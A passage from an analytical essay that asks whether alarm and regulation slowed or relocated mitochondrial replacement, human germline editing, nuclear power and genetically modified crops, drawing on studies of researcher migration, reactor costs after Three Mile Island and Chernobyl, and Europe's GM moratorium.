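Zhang tried again with a Jordanian couple who had lost two children to a mitochondrial disease, and in April 2016 they had a son. According to the FDA, Zhang's team had exported the embryo to Mexico, where it was transferred to the mother. Zhang told New Scientist that Mexico had "no rules". The work had left the United States because nobody there had permission to do it. A budget rule that stops the FDA from reviewing such applications was not the cause, because Congress passed it only in December 2015, when the pregnancy was already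 well advanced. Tests on the newborn found low levels of the faulty DNA, but the parents declined further routine testing, so doctors learned little about how such children develop.

British scientists took much longer. A team in Newcastle received a research licence in 2005. Parliament legalised treatment in 2015, and the regulator licensed the Newcastle clinic in 2017 but still had to approve each patient. In July 2025 the team reported in the New England Journal of Medicine that 22 women had begun the treatment. Seven had given birth to eight babies, including twins, and another was pregnant. All eight babies were healthy at birth. Tests found no faulty mitochondrial DNA in five. In the other three, at most about a fifth of the mitochondrial DNA was faulty, well below the levels at which disease usually appears.

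So the licence kept the work in Britain, with patients whom the regulator had approved and results that other doctors could examine. The work was less visible to the public, and the regulator confirmed the first births in 2023 only after a newspaper made a freedom of information request. British law allows mitochondrial replacement only to prevent serious mitochondrial disease, so the licence did not keep other uses in Britain. In January 2017 a clinic in Kyiv announced a birth after using a similar method to treat infertility.

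Measured by the date of the first baby, the licence did slow the treatment. Zhang announced a live birth nearly nine years before the Newcastle team published. Some of the 12 years between the research licence and the clinic's licence went on safety experiments that a careful team would have done anyway, and some on consultation and legislation. Doctors could not learn how often the method works from Zhang's single case, a boy with little follow-up, but the Newcastle results begin to show this. Australia legalised mitochondrial replacement under its own licensing scheme in 2022, before the British results were out, which suggests that a supervised programme can also make other governments more willing to allow the work.

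## Did alarm over human germline editing stop it or move it?

Germline editing can change any part of a child's DNA, whereas mitochondrial replacement affects only a few dozen genes. It became practical after 2012, when scientists adapted a bacterial defence against viruses into CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen point. *Innovation and Interdependence* (O'Brien-Udry and Pratt, 2024), a study of how researchers and the public reacted to CRISPR, reports that designing a template for an edit cost $1,000 with rival methods and $65 with CRISPR by 2019.

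Fertility clinics already own much of the equipment needed for germline editing, and embryos and patients can both cross borders. So if restrictions mainly move work elsewhere, germline editing should have been one of the easiest technologies to move.

### Three children in China

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist at a university in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited with CRISPR when they were embryos. The edits were meant to make the girls immune to HIV by disabling a gene that the virus uses to enter cells. Their father had HIV, but clinics could already prevent infection by washing the sperm, so the girls bore the risks of editing for little benefit. A second woman was already pregnant with a third edited child, who was born in 2019.

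Chinese state media briefly celebrated the twins before the authorities opened an investigation. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, and a senior colleague accused He Jiankui of "jeopardizing the entire field of genetic engineering". In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for "illegal medical practice" and convicted two colleagues.

Chinese prosecutors had few laws to choose from. Health ministry guidelines from 2003 barred clinics from implanting genetically altered embryos but set no criminal penalty. The legislature has since added one, and since March 2021 anyone who implants an edited or cloned embryo in a woman can face up to seven years in prison. In July 2024, official ethical guidelines also ruled out clinical research on germline editing. O'Brien-Udry and Pratt note that some experts still doubt whether China's rules go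 far enough.

He Jiankui's experiment is poor evidence that scientists move to countries with weaker rules. Weak rules in China made the experiment easier, but he had not gone there to take advantage of them. He returned from the United States in 2012 to take up the university post, before anyone had edited a human embryo with CRISPR. The court found that his group had forged its ethical approval, so the group was breaking rules at home.

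### Russia declines the opening

In March 2019, 18 scientists from seven countries, including two pioneers of CRISPR, called for a moratorium of about five years on using edited embryos to start pregnancies. Their proposal exempted laboratory research on embryos that would not be implanted. Other prominent geneticists opposed the moratorium, and it did not lead to a treaty. The World Health Organization issued nonbinding recommendations in 2021.

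Three months after that call, Denis Rebrikov, a molecular biologist at a large state fertility centre in Moscow, told the journal Nature that he wanted to implant edited embryos too. Rebrikov first proposed disabling the same gene as He Jiankui, in embryos of women with HIV whose drugs were not working well. Rebrikov then proposed editing embryos for couples in which both partners were deaf because of the same faulty gene. All their children would inherit the deafness, so choosing among their embryos could not prevent it. He said he would ask the government for permission, but in October 2019 the Russian health ministry called implanting edited embryos premature and endorsed the World Health Organization's advice against it. No pregnancy is known to have followed.

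Russia's refusal is hard to explain if rival states take up whatever research others abandon. Russia had a qualified scientist with a laboratory, its law did not clearly forbid the procedure, and Western countries were not pursuing it. The government also wanted gene editing in general, and in 2020 it announced a partnership with the oil company Rosneft to develop the technology. It still refused to allow germline editing, the use that had caused outrage elsewhere.

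No government is publicly known to have sponsored the birth of edited children. A secret programme is possible, but a state seems to have little to gain by hurrying, because the children would take about twenty years to grow up and geneticists don't know which edits would make them better soldiers or scientists.

### The American rule and its neighbours

The United States had acted three years before the scandal in China. In April 2015 a Chinese team reported the first attempt to edit human embryos, using embryos that could not have developed into children. That December, Congress added a rule to the FDA's budget that also blocks mitochondrial replacement. The FDA may not spend money even to acknowledge an application for a trial that would start a pregnancy with an embryo whose heritable DNA has been deliberately changed. The law then treats the application as never received, so the trial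 cannot lawfully begin.

The rule lapses unless Congress renews it with each budget. In 2019 a House subcommittee dropped it, and the full committee restored it within weeks. The births in China came after the rule was first adopted, but they probably made it harder to remove.

American scientists may still edit embryos in the laboratory if they use private money and do not start a pregnancy. Other countries also distinguish laboratory research from pregnancy. In 2020 the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues surveyed national policies and found 75 countries that prohibited pregnancies with edited embryos, five of them with possible exceptions. They found none that expressly permitted such pregnancies, so a scientist shut out of one country would have to find another that had no rule or did not enforce one.

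### Companies with plans to go abroad

For several years after the prison sentence, hardly anyone openly tried to take embryo editing into clinics. Aleksei Mikhalchenko, a biologist who edited embryos at Oregon Health & Science University, told Undark (*Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance*, 2026) that in six years he had seen no sign that people wanted to. But several companies appeared in 2025, and Mikhalchenko left the university that June to help start one of them, e184 Repro.

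The best funded is Preventive, in San Francisco, which has raised nearly $30 million. Its backers include Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive; his husband, Oliver Mulherin; and Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. The Wall Street Journal reported that Preventive was considering tests in the United Arab Emirates, where embryo editing is legal, according to The Independent. Katherine Long, one of the Journal's reporters, told KQED the company was exploring several jurisdictions. But Baylis and colleagues listed the Emirates among the five countries with a ban that allowed exceptions, so the rules there may be more restrictive than The Independent's description suggests.

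Business Standard (2025) reported that Preventive has promised not to begin human trials until it has established that editing is safe. According to the news digest Particle News, its co-founder Lucas Harrington also denied that Preventive was preparing to implant an edited embryo or working with a couple to do so.

*The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies*, from the Center for Genetics and Society, a group critical of germline editing, cites a Bloomberg report that the California company Bootstrap Bio might start trials in Honduras in 2026 or 2027. The company closed in late 2025 without having started any. Its founder, Chase Denecke, told the Financial Times that it had simply failed to raise more money, and that few venture capitalists understood the technology or how it could become a business. He expected the first customers to be couples who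 would travel to countries with lax rules on IVF. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI奥尔特曼参投，“设计婴儿”是一门怎样的生意？* (2026) summarises the October 2026 Financial Times report containing these remarks.

Manhattan Genomics, in New York, announced a team of eminent scientific advisers in October 2025 and had stopped work by the end of the year. Its founders, Cathy Tie and Eriona Hysolli, had fallen out over where the company should operate. WIRED's *Designer Baby Companies Are in Turmoil* (2026) links the dispute to an entity in the Cayman Islands. Tie said the company had returned all its capital to investors. She launched another embryo-editing company, Origin Genomics, on 19 March 2026, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*.

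Three of these companies considered foreign bases, but none is known to have started a pregnancy in one. The search for a permissive country helped to break up Manhattan Genomics, and a foreign base would have required Bootstrap Bio's customers to travel. Alarm also affected investors directly. Will Harborne of LongGame Ventures told the Financial Times that ethical concerns made his firm unwilling to invest in embryo editing for now, and Hysolli said that uncertainty about regulation could deter other investors.

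Patent owners also restrict germline editing, and moving abroad may not remove that restriction. The Broad Institute in Massachusetts, where scientists developed two newer and more precise forms of CRISPR, told Undark that its written licences prohibit any use to modify the human germline. A company planning to sell the treatment needs such a licence, though non-profit institutions and government agencies don't need one for internal research.

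Meanwhile, laboratory research has continued in the United States. Nucleus Genomics, which sells embryo screening for $9,999, pays for germline editing research at Columbia University and hopes to offer editing to its customers eventually. Tangermann (2026) reported in June, in *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"*, that scientists had edited human embryos at the single-cell stage. Researchers did not need to leave the country for this work, but its funders and the people hoping to profit from it changed.

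There may have been unannounced births. He Jiankui worked in secret until the twins were born, and a clinic that knew about his prison sentence would have more reason to keep quiet. But secrecy is harder for a business than for a lone experimenter, because a business has to find customers and reassure them with results. Fyodor Urnov, a geneticist at Berkeley who opposes the companies, told the Financial Times that it pained him to say they could not be stopped. Nearly eight years after the first births, two of the companies have stopped because of lack of money and internal quarrels.

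### Would it have arrived by now anyway?

Much of the delay has technical causes. The original form of CRISPR cuts both strands of the DNA and leaves the cell to repair the break. The cut may fall in the wrong place, the repair may insert the wrong code, and occasionally the cell loses a whole chromosome. In a 2020 study that Undark describes, nearly nine in ten cells showed signs of edits in the wrong place. The Broad Institute's newer methods avoid cutting both strands. In a recent experiment on ordinary body cells, one of these methods produced unintended insertions or deletions in fewer than one edit in 500, but scientists have tested such methods much less in embryos.

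Embryo editing also faces the problem of mosaicism, in which CRISPR edits some of an embryo's cells and misses others, or edits them differently. This happens often. A clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing, so a good result proves little about the rest. In 2020 a joint report by the American and British scientific academies found it "difficult to envision" a test that could show before implantation whether all the cells had been edited correctly. Any mistake could also pass to the child's descendants.

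Few families would need embryo editing even if it worked. Parents at risk of passing on a disease can usually have several embryos tested and choose a healthy one. Editing has a clear advantage only for couples whose embryos would all inherit the disease. A 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders estimated that such couples account for fewer than a dozen American births a year. The academies' report estimated that there are up to 200 such couples in India for the blood disorder beta thalassaemia, and possibly thousands in sub-Saharan Africa for sickle cell disease.

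This leaves companies with a small market for disease prevention. At a meeting in Berkeley in June 2025, the biologist Max Berry argued that editing offered no real benefit in preventing disease and that its only use was enhancement, such as making children taller or cleverer. The market for enhancement could be enormous, but it is also the use that people find most alarming. Experts doubt that editing would work for a trait like intelligence, because many genes each have a small effect on it.

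Gene editing in patients' body cells, which makes changes their children do not inherit, is a rough comparison. Companies invested heavily in it, and it met far less moral objection. Even so, regulators did not approve the first CRISPR treatment, for sickle cell disease, until late 2023, eleven years after the tool appeared. Germline editing has a harder safety problem and fewer patients, so even a careful, well-funded programme might not have produced a treatment by 2026.

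However, the technical and moral obstacles are hard to separate. Mikhalchenko thinks that mosaicism has received too little attention and that the right team, with enough money, could solve it for particular diseases in a few years. If he is right, some of the technical delay results from alarm, because Congress denies federal money to research that harms embryos and many investors stay away.

Alarm had a clearer effect on premature attempts. He Jiankui showed in 2018 that someone willing to ignore the technical problems could start pregnancies straight away, and Rebrikov was ready to go next. Immature technology had not held back either man, but a prison sentence stopped He and a ministry's refusal stopped Rebrikov. The case that alarm slowed germline editing is therefore much stronger for reckless use than for safe treatment, since nobody can estimate when safe treatment will arrive.

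### Do gene researchers leave strict countries?

A few companies and two willing scientists are too small a sample to show how researchers in general respond to rules. O'Brien-Udry and Pratt, who looked for a wider pattern, argue that a breakthrough increases regulatory arbitrage under three conditions: it raises the money or prestige to be won, countries' rules differ, and researchers and companies are free to move. All three conditions held for gene research as a whole, but countries' rules on pregnancies with edited embryos barely differed, because so many countries forbade them and none expressly allowed them.

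Their study therefore covers gene research as a whole. They combined three published surveys of national rules into one strictness score for each of 39 countries, from −2.1 to 3.3. They then collected about 120,000 papers on genetic engineering from 2002 to 2021, by more than 100,000 researchers, and used the institutions named on the papers to infer where each researcher worked. To exclude people CRISPR had drawn into the field, they kept only researchers who had published before 2012.

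For every pair of countries, O'Brien-Udry and Pratt counted the moves in each direction each year. In 2005, 12 researchers went from Japan to Britain and 10 went the other way, while 737 stayed in Britain. If CRISPR had made weak rules more attractive, moves towards the stricter country in each pair should have become relatively less common after 2012. They allowed for differences in national income, research spending, patenting and the quality of universities.

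They found the expected shift, but it was tiny. After 2012, each extra point of strictness relative to another country was associated with about 0.03 fewer researchers a year arriving from that country. Added up over all the country pairs, this implies that a strict country like Germany lost about 31 gene researchers between 2012 and 2019, or roughly four a year. They don't give Germany's total, but four is about 0.5% of the number who stayed in Britain in 2005.

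Even this estimate is fragile. The three surveys behind the scores came out in 2014, 2016 and 2020, yet each country has the same score throughout. The study therefore compares strict countries with lax ones, and cannot show what happens when a country changes its rules. Causation could also run the other way, if countries with a thriving gene industry kept their rules loose to please it.

O'Brien-Udry and Pratt checked whether researchers on mental health and eating disorders, who have no reason to care about gene-editing rules, had moved similarly. They found no significant shift, but the margin of error was wide enough to include one as large as the shift among gene researchers. The check therefore does not rule out that countries classed as permissive, such as China and the United States, attracted researchers for reasons unrelated to those rules.

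Shared names may also have distorted the count. The study excluded only names that appeared at least 100 times, so two people with the same less common name could look like one person who had moved. Because Chinese science was growing fast after 2012, such false matches would tend to show people moving to China.

Strict countries also fell behind in gene therapy trials and gene-editing patents after 2012. Each additional point of strictness was associated with about one fewer trial and 180 fewer patent applications a year, though the result for trials was only weakly significant. If researchers in strict countries had been sending the forbidden parts of their work abroad, they might have written more papers with foreign colleagues, but they did not write significantly more. These figures don't show whether the missing trials and patents reappeared elsewhere, so they can't be used to estimate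 the displacement share.

South Korea is a more concrete example of relocation. The cloning researcher Woo Suk Hwang told the New York Times in 2004 that his team would move abroad if the government banned its work. In 2005 it emerged that Hwang had fabricated results and pressed junior colleagues to donate eggs, and the government tightened the law. Korean scientists then did embryo research abroad. One group cloned human embryos in Los Angeles, and another joined work in Oregon to repair a faulty gene in embryos.

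### Scandals that cross borders

Besides arbitrage, O'Brien-Udry and Pratt's argument concerns backlash spillover, which they tested on 1,075 Americans in July 2020. All participants read a short introduction to gene editing. Some then read an invented news story about scientists who had caused an outcry by deleting genes linked to cancer from a group of babies. The researchers randomly set the story in the United States, Britain or China. Participants then rated their agreement with four statements on a scale from 0 to 10.

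The table shows how far each story changed the average rating on three of the statements, compared with people who read only the introduction.

| Setting of the scandal | Patients should have access to gene-editing treatment | Government should fund the research | Most US scientists act safely and responsibly |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | −0.52 | −0.55 | −0.38 |
| Britain | −0.37 | −0.64 | −0.06 |
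| China | −0.82 | −0.91 | −0.45 |

The British story had no clear effect on trust in American scientists, and its effect on access was weakly significant. The Chinese story had the largest effects, but the differences between foreign and domestic scandals were within the margin of error. Americans held misconduct abroad against their own scientists about as much as misconduct at home.

None of the stories increased agreement with the fourth statement, which called for stricter regulation. Most people already wanted it, so their ratings had little room to rise. The participants also answered immediately after reading about an "outcry", so we don't know how they felt a month later.

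O'Brien-Udry and Pratt examined about 50,000 Twitter posts mentioning CRISPR from before and after He Jiankui's announcement. Their measure of positive language fell from 0.61 to 0.50, and expressions of moral outrage increased. The tone worsened in every country with enough posts to examine. The study included only English-language posts, and people who write about CRISPR are hardly typical of the public, but the change happened well outside China.

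O'Brien-Udry and Pratt suspect that gene-editing work moves to countries with lax rules, where scandals are more likely, and that these scandals lead governments to tighten their rules until fewer lax countries are left. They found more retracted gene-editing papers in countries with weaker rules, which would fit the idea that scandals are more likely there. But the link between weaker rules and the share of papers retracted was not statistically significant, so these countries may simply publish more. The idea that scandals lead to tighter rules has better support, since South Korea and China both tightened their laws after scandals of their own.

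Spillover also gives scientists a reason to restrain colleagues in other countries. In 2025 three organisations for gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable editing. Their field treats patients who are already alive. It would gain little from edited babies, but could lose public money and patients' trust if something went wrong with one. Urnov, who works on such treatments, told the Financial Times he hoped the damage to the treatments would be minimal. An embryo editor who moves to a country with lax rules escapes the rules at home, but still faces opposition from other gene scientists, who would share the blame for a scandal wherever it happened.

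## Did opposition to nuclear power and modified crops slow them or shift them abroad?

Hardly anyone was making money from edited embryos, so few people lost much by giving them up. Nuclear power and genetically modified crops had large companies behind them when opposition grew, and anyone who took over abandoned work could expect to make money from it. If restrictions usually push work abroad, we would expect both industries to have moved.

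### Delay, redesign and the cost of American reactors

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, lost its coolant and partly melted. *The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (Poberejsky and Gex, 2024) puts the average radiation dose nearby at less than two days of natural background radiation. Public opinion still turned against nuclear power. In April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded and burned for days, spreading fallout across much of Europe.

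American opponents could slow construction well before either accident. A utility needed one licence to build a reactor and another to run it, and citizens could contest both. They seldom won outright. The political scientist Herbert Kitschelt noted in *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986) that no appeal court in the United States or West Germany had permanently revoked a licence. But delay was expensive, because utilities borrowed heavily to build and paid interest for years before a plant sold any electricity. If a utility spends the same sum at the end of each year and borrows at 8 percent, interest adds about 17 percent to the bill when the work takes five years and 58 percent when it takes twelve. The delay alone makes the reactor about a third more expensive.

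Opposition also changed plant designs. In 1971 campaigners against the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland won a court ruling that affected 88 reactors and forced regulators to rewrite their rules. Pielke (2026) reports in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* that the number of federal guides to acceptable design and construction grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. Regulators often applied new guides to half-built plants, and builders sometimes had to tear out finished work.

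More changes followed Three Mile Island. Pielke cites a study by Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus of reactors under construction in 1979 that opened later. The median cost of these reactors was 2.8 times that of earlier ones, and they took 2.2 times as long to build. They made up about a third of the American fleet, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*. The cost figures are "overnight" costs, which leave out interest, so they reflect extra work rather than interest that built up during delays. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) objected in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”* that leaving out interest gives a misleading picture of what nuclear plants cost. The comparison also overstates the accident's effect, because the earlier group includes cheap reactors from the 1960s and costs had been rising throughout the 1970s.

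The accident at Three Mile Island gave local opponents of the Shoreham plant on Long Island a veto. Afterward, regulators required an evacuation plan for the area around each reactor. In 1983 Suffolk County declared that nobody could safely evacuate its part of Long Island and refused to help plan an evacuation. The utility finished the plant anyway, for nearly $6 billion, but agreed in 1989 to close it without ever having sold its power commercially.

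Opposition accounts for only part of the rise in reactor costs. In *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) found that indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, made up 72 percent of the increase in the cost of one standard American reactor between 1976 and 1987. According to a government cost database, the causes were a growing number of safety rules, constant redesign and low morale among workers. But Eash-Gates and colleagues also found that safety rules explained only part of the rise, up to 2017, in the cost of the containment building, the heavy shell around a reactor. Workers on site had also become much less productive than the industry expected.

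### Would American utilities have stopped anyway?

Forty percent of American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the Three Mile Island accident (Hultman and Koomey 2013). Utilities had ordered reactors when demand for electricity was doubling every ten years, but demand grew much more slowly after the oil crisis of 1973. A public power company in Washington State tried to build five reactors of three different designs at once, which led to one of the largest municipal bond defaults in American history. American utilities placed their last reactor orders of the century in 1978, and they eventually cancelled every reactor ordered after 1974.

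Poberejsky and Gex accept that the industry was in trouble but argue that the accident made things far worse. Between 1980 and 1984 utilities abandoned 32 reactors that were under construction, compared with three before the accident. Abandoning a half-built reactor costs much more than cancelling a planned one, so the increase shows a real change in behaviour, though falling demand and high interest rates in those years could also have caused some of it.

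They also estimated how many reactors the United States would have had without the accident, using a blend of other countries as a stand-in. The United States ended up with about 200 fewer reactors than this estimate. But countries such as France and Japan had little coal or gas of their own, which gave them more reason to keep building reactors after the oil crisis. In a comparison with such countries, some of the gap may be due to America's cheap coal rather than the accident.

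Cheap fuel has also mattered more recently. Physics Today lists low natural gas prices and slow growth in electricity demand among the reasons for the expected decline of the American reactor fleet. Alarm probably ended many American projects that were already losing money, but it can't explain why orders had stopped by 1978.

### Fewer reactors after Chernobyl

*The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024), a preliminary paper, compares how fast the number of working reactors grew before and after Chernobyl in 34 countries with nuclear power stations. It counts 15 of them as democracies, based on a widely used score for 1985. The table shows how many more or fewer reactors the average country added each year after the accident than before it.

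| Countries | Simple comparison | Allowing for national income | Allowing for each country's own trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 34 | −0.30 | −0.68 | −0.61 |
| 15 democracies | −0.70 | −1.19 | −1.01 |
| 19 others | +0.01 | −0.28 | −0.30 |

The fall was much larger in democracies, though they also had more reactors to begin with, 294 of the world's 363 in 1985. Makarin and colleagues multiplied the smallest of their three worldwide figures by 34 countries and 38 years to get 389 missing reactors, more than the world had in 1985. The same calculation with the other two figures would give about 790 and 880.

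The design is weak because every country was exposed to Chernobyl at the same time, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. Anything else that slowed construction after 1986 therefore counts as an effect of the accident. Reactors also take years to build, so the number that opened in the late 1980s depended largely on orders from the 1970s. In the United States, the supply of new reactors would have run out soon after 1986 even without Chernobyl. Makarin and colleagues extend earlier trends to calculate that Chernobyl led to 173 fewer reactors there, while Poberejsky and Gex attribute a similar number to Three Mile Island. The two estimates largely count the same missing reactors, so they cannot both be right.

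The study also counts France's slowdown with those of other countries, even though France built little after the early 1990s partly because it already had more nuclear capacity than it needed.

The contrast between democracies and other countries is also less clear than it looks. South Korea and Taiwan count as undemocratic because of their scores in 1985, but both soon became democracies, and South Korea kept building reactors. Most of the undemocratic group consists of former communist countries whose economies collapsed around 1990. In a secret report written before the collapse, the CIA (1987) attributed most of the Soviet shortfall in new plants to long-standing problems with manufacturing and construction. Public alarm did stop construction in Soviet Ukraine once people could vote on it. In the new elections of 1990, environmental campaigners pressed candidates to oppose nuclear power,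 and the parliament declared a five-year moratorium on new plants, as The Nation's *30 Years After the Chernobyl Meltdown* recounts.

Makarin and colleagues have stronger evidence on who used the alarm. After Chernobyl, members of Congress who received more money from fossil fuel companies became less likely than others to vote for nuclear power, especially on close votes. There was no such gap before the accident. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by the miners' unions began to give many more speeches against nuclear energy than their colleagues. Of the anti-nuclear speeches in the study, 43 percent mentioned coal and 10 percent mentioned Chernobyl. The union-sponsored members did not start talking more about health or clean air, so a general concern for safety is an unlikely explanation.

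Clancy argues that restrictions are hard to keep because the few who lose from them are organised. Nuclear power complicates this argument because it also had organised opponents who gained from each restriction. A coal company has a reason to keep lobbying for as long as reactors compete with it, whereas frightened citizens may lose interest after a year.

The link between public alarm and closure is most direct in Italy. In November 1987, almost 80 percent of voters in a referendum chose to repeal three laws that supported nuclear power. The government suspended one new plant and shut another, and Italy closed all its reactors in the following years. One of the repealed laws had allowed Enel, the national electricity company, to join nuclear projects abroad, so voters had tried to block relocation as well. But Enel later bought into nuclear plants in Slovakia and Spain, and Italy imports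 a good deal of French nuclear electricity. *The "go-stop-go" of Italian civil nuclear programs* (2017) suggests that politicians may have welcomed the vote as a way out of a programme that was already failing.

### Why similar protests had different results

France also saw large protests, but its nuclear programme stayed on schedule. In the mid-1970s the French public was even more hostile to nuclear power than the American public, according to Resources' *French Lessons*, and riot police cleared protesters from construction sites in 1977. Resources' *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe* reports that after Three Mile Island, over 75 percent of French people polled thought that a similar accident could happen in France and that nobody would tell them the truth about it.

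Kitschelt's 1986 study of France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany attributes the difference to the political system that protesters faced. A system is open if critics can influence its decisions, for example through several political parties or an independent legislature. It is strong if the government can carry out its decisions, which is easier when administration is centralised, the state has firm control of the economy and courts have little independence from ministers. Honda (1997) describes in *Political Process Approach* how Kitschelt classified each country, and Kitschelt's notes give the average delay to nuclear plants by 1984.

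| Country | Open to critics? | Able to carry out its plans? | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | No | Yes | 16 months |
| Sweden | Yes | Yes | 26 months |
| West Germany | No | No | 56 months |
| United States | Yes | No | 86 months |

Delays to nuclear plants were long where governments were weak, whether or not critics had official channels for influencing policy. Access to those channels affected how people protested and whether official policy changed. Swedish opponents worked largely through political parties and a 1980 referendum, after which parliament decided to finish the country's twelve reactors and build no more. American opponents worked through hearings and courts, where they could obstruct plants without persuading the government to change its policy. West Germans had fewer official channels, and in 1975 thousands of them occupied the site of a planned plant at Wyhl,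 which the utility never built.

A rival explanation is that France, which had no strong oil companies, needed nuclear power so badly that it protected its nuclear program from protest. Kitschelt answered that West Germany and Sweden also had fairly weak energy industries, yet both retreated from nuclear power.

The theory fits all four countries, but this is a weak test because each of its four combinations has only one example. Honda also reports critics' complaints that the theory cannot explain why movements change over time, and that it explains how people protest better than what governments then do. Still, unlike a simple link between alarm and slowdown, it can explain why the French, who were at least as worried as the Americans, got their reactors almost six years sooner relative to plan.

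French reactors also stayed much cheaper. Pielke notes that reactors in one French series took 65 to 90 months each to build and their price rose only modestly, while American plants of the late 1970s often took 150 to 200 months. Protest does not explain the whole difference, because France had one state-owned utility building the same design repeatedly. Koomey and colleagues accuse Lovering's team, whose data Pielke uses, of ignoring problems with the French figures.

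### Did the reactors move to China and Russia?

Almost all new reactor construction is now in China and Russia. The International Energy Agency's *Global Energy Review 2026* counts ten reactors on which construction began in 2025, nine in China and one in Russia. The World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Outlook Report 2026* counts a second in Russia. Of the reactors begun over the past decade, 94 percent were Chinese or Russian designs.

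Reactor building in China is weak evidence of relocation, because a Chinese reactor supplies Chinese homes and factories and cannot replace a cancelled plant in Ohio. People there burned coal and gas instead or kept old reactors running for longer. China also had its own reasons to build, including fast-growing demand for electricity and filthy air from coal. It began building a large plant at Daya Bay with French technology in 1987, and most of its expansion came after 2005, decades after American orders had stopped.

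China also responded to alarm about nuclear power. After the meltdowns at Fukushima in March 2011, the government suspended approvals for new reactors for more than a year and halted plans for inland plants. In 2013, officials in the southern city of Jiangmen cancelled a uranium processing plant within days of a street protest.

A rough calculation gives a ceiling on the displacement share. Makarin and colleagues' simple comparison for democracies shows 0.696 fewer reactors per country per year, which implies about 397 missing reactors across 15 countries over 38 years. China has 64 operable reactors and 37 under construction, according to IntelliNews' *Nuclear generation hits fresh record as Asia drives expansion* (2026). If the Western retreat had caused China to build all 101, the displacement share would be 101 out of 397, or 25 percent.

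The true figure is probably far lower, since China would have built most of its reactors anyway. A narrower count includes only the 12 reactors that French, Canadian and American companies supplied to China, because their engineers were doing work there that they could no longer do at home. That gives 3 percent, though China might have bought some of those 12 even if the West had kept building.

The statistical margin around the 397 is roughly 140 to 650, which would put the ceiling between 15 and 70 percent. The calculation also leaves out Russia, treats all reactors as equal in size, and assumes that Chernobyl caused the whole decline. If high costs and weak demand caused much of the decline, alarm stopped fewer reactors, and any that moved abroad would be a larger share of those stopped.

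Relocation is more plausible in the export business. Russia's state nuclear company, Rosatom, is building reactors in Turkey, Bangladesh and Egypt that Western companies might have supplied if they had kept their workforces and factories busy at home. Construction skill has certainly shifted abroad. Pielke reports that China's latest reactors cost about $1,300 per kilowatt of capacity, compared with about $10,800 for two recent reactors at Vogtle, in Georgia. Eash-Gates and colleagues caution that outsiders have rarely been able to check costs in China, but accounting alone can't explain such a wide gap. Nuclear growth still slowed worldwide, and total capacity did not grow in 2025 because closures cancelled out the new plants.

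### Europe stops approving modified crops

Genetically modified crops met their strongest opposition in Europe. Most of these crops carry inserted genes that let them survive a weedkiller or poison insects that eat them. The first large American harvests reached European ports in late 1996, a few months after the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected beef. Few Europeans were inclined to trust assurances about food. By 1999 many supermarkets had removed modified ingredients from their own-brand products, so farmers had little reason to grow such crops even where the law allowed it.

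The European Union (EU) stopped approving new modified crops in late 1998. In June 1999 five governments, including those of France and Italy, announced that they would block further approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing. No law imposed this moratorium, which lasted until the EU allowed imports of a modified sweetcorn in May 2004. Since 1998 the EU has approved only one modified crop for planting, a starch potato from the German chemical company BASF, and a court annulled that approval in 2013. A 2015 law let each country ban cultivation, and 17 did so.

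Applications for field trials of modified crops in Europe fell by about three-quarters between 1998 and 2001, from more than 200 a year. American regulators approved roughly 1,000 trials a year in the late 1990s. Approvals peaked at 1,194 in 2002 and then averaged about 800 a year. If Europe's trials had simply moved to the United States, the American number should have risen and stayed high. But each American permit later covered many more combinations of genes, so the count understates how much research was done there.

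Some companies moved crop biotechnology work from Europe to the United States. The Swiss firm Syngenta announced in 2004 that it would shift its British crop biotechnology research to North Carolina. In January 2012 BASF said that it would move the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business from Germany to Raleigh, in the same state, because most European consumers, farmers and politicians did not accept the technology. About 140 European jobs would move or disappear, though BASF kept laboratories in Ghent and Berlin. It also stopped developing crops intended only for Europe, so even in this best-known case of relocation, some of the work ended instead of moving. BASF also had a commercial reason to move, because its main customers were already in the Americas.

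Farming of modified crops grew elsewhere throughout the moratorium, from about 28 million hectares in 1998 to 81 million in 2004, and has since passed 200 million. Most of the land is in the United States, Brazil, Argentina, Canada and India. Little of this growth was displaced from Europe, which had hardly grown modified crops and has never been a major producer of soya or cotton. European farmers still feed their animals large amounts of imported modified soya.

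### The crops that nobody finished

Total planted area does not show the loss of variety in modified crops. Gregory Graff, David Zilberman and Alan Bennett reported in *Nature Biotechnology* in 2009 that development of crops with better nutrition, taste or processing qualities, the ones most likely to appeal to shoppers, had declined since the late 1990s. Companies kept selling soybeans, maize, cotton and oilseed rape with weedkiller tolerance and insect resistance, which appeal to farmers.

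Some of the abandoned crops were American. Monsanto, then the leading seed company, gave up its insect-resistant potato in 2001 after large food companies rejected it. In 2004 it shelved a modified wheat because farmers in the United States and Canada feared losing customers in Europe and Japan. In 2020 Argentina became the first country to approve a modified wheat for farming, but it made sales conditional on Brazil agreeing to import the wheat. Zambia refused modified maize as food aid during a famine in 2002, partly because it feared losing exports to Europe.

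Trade therefore spread the effects of Europe's alarm to countries with permissive laws. A developer could move its laboratory to North Carolina, but farmers still needed buyers for the wheat. This differs from the backlash spillover that O'Brien-Udry and Pratt studied, because North American farmers could act on European fears without sharing them.

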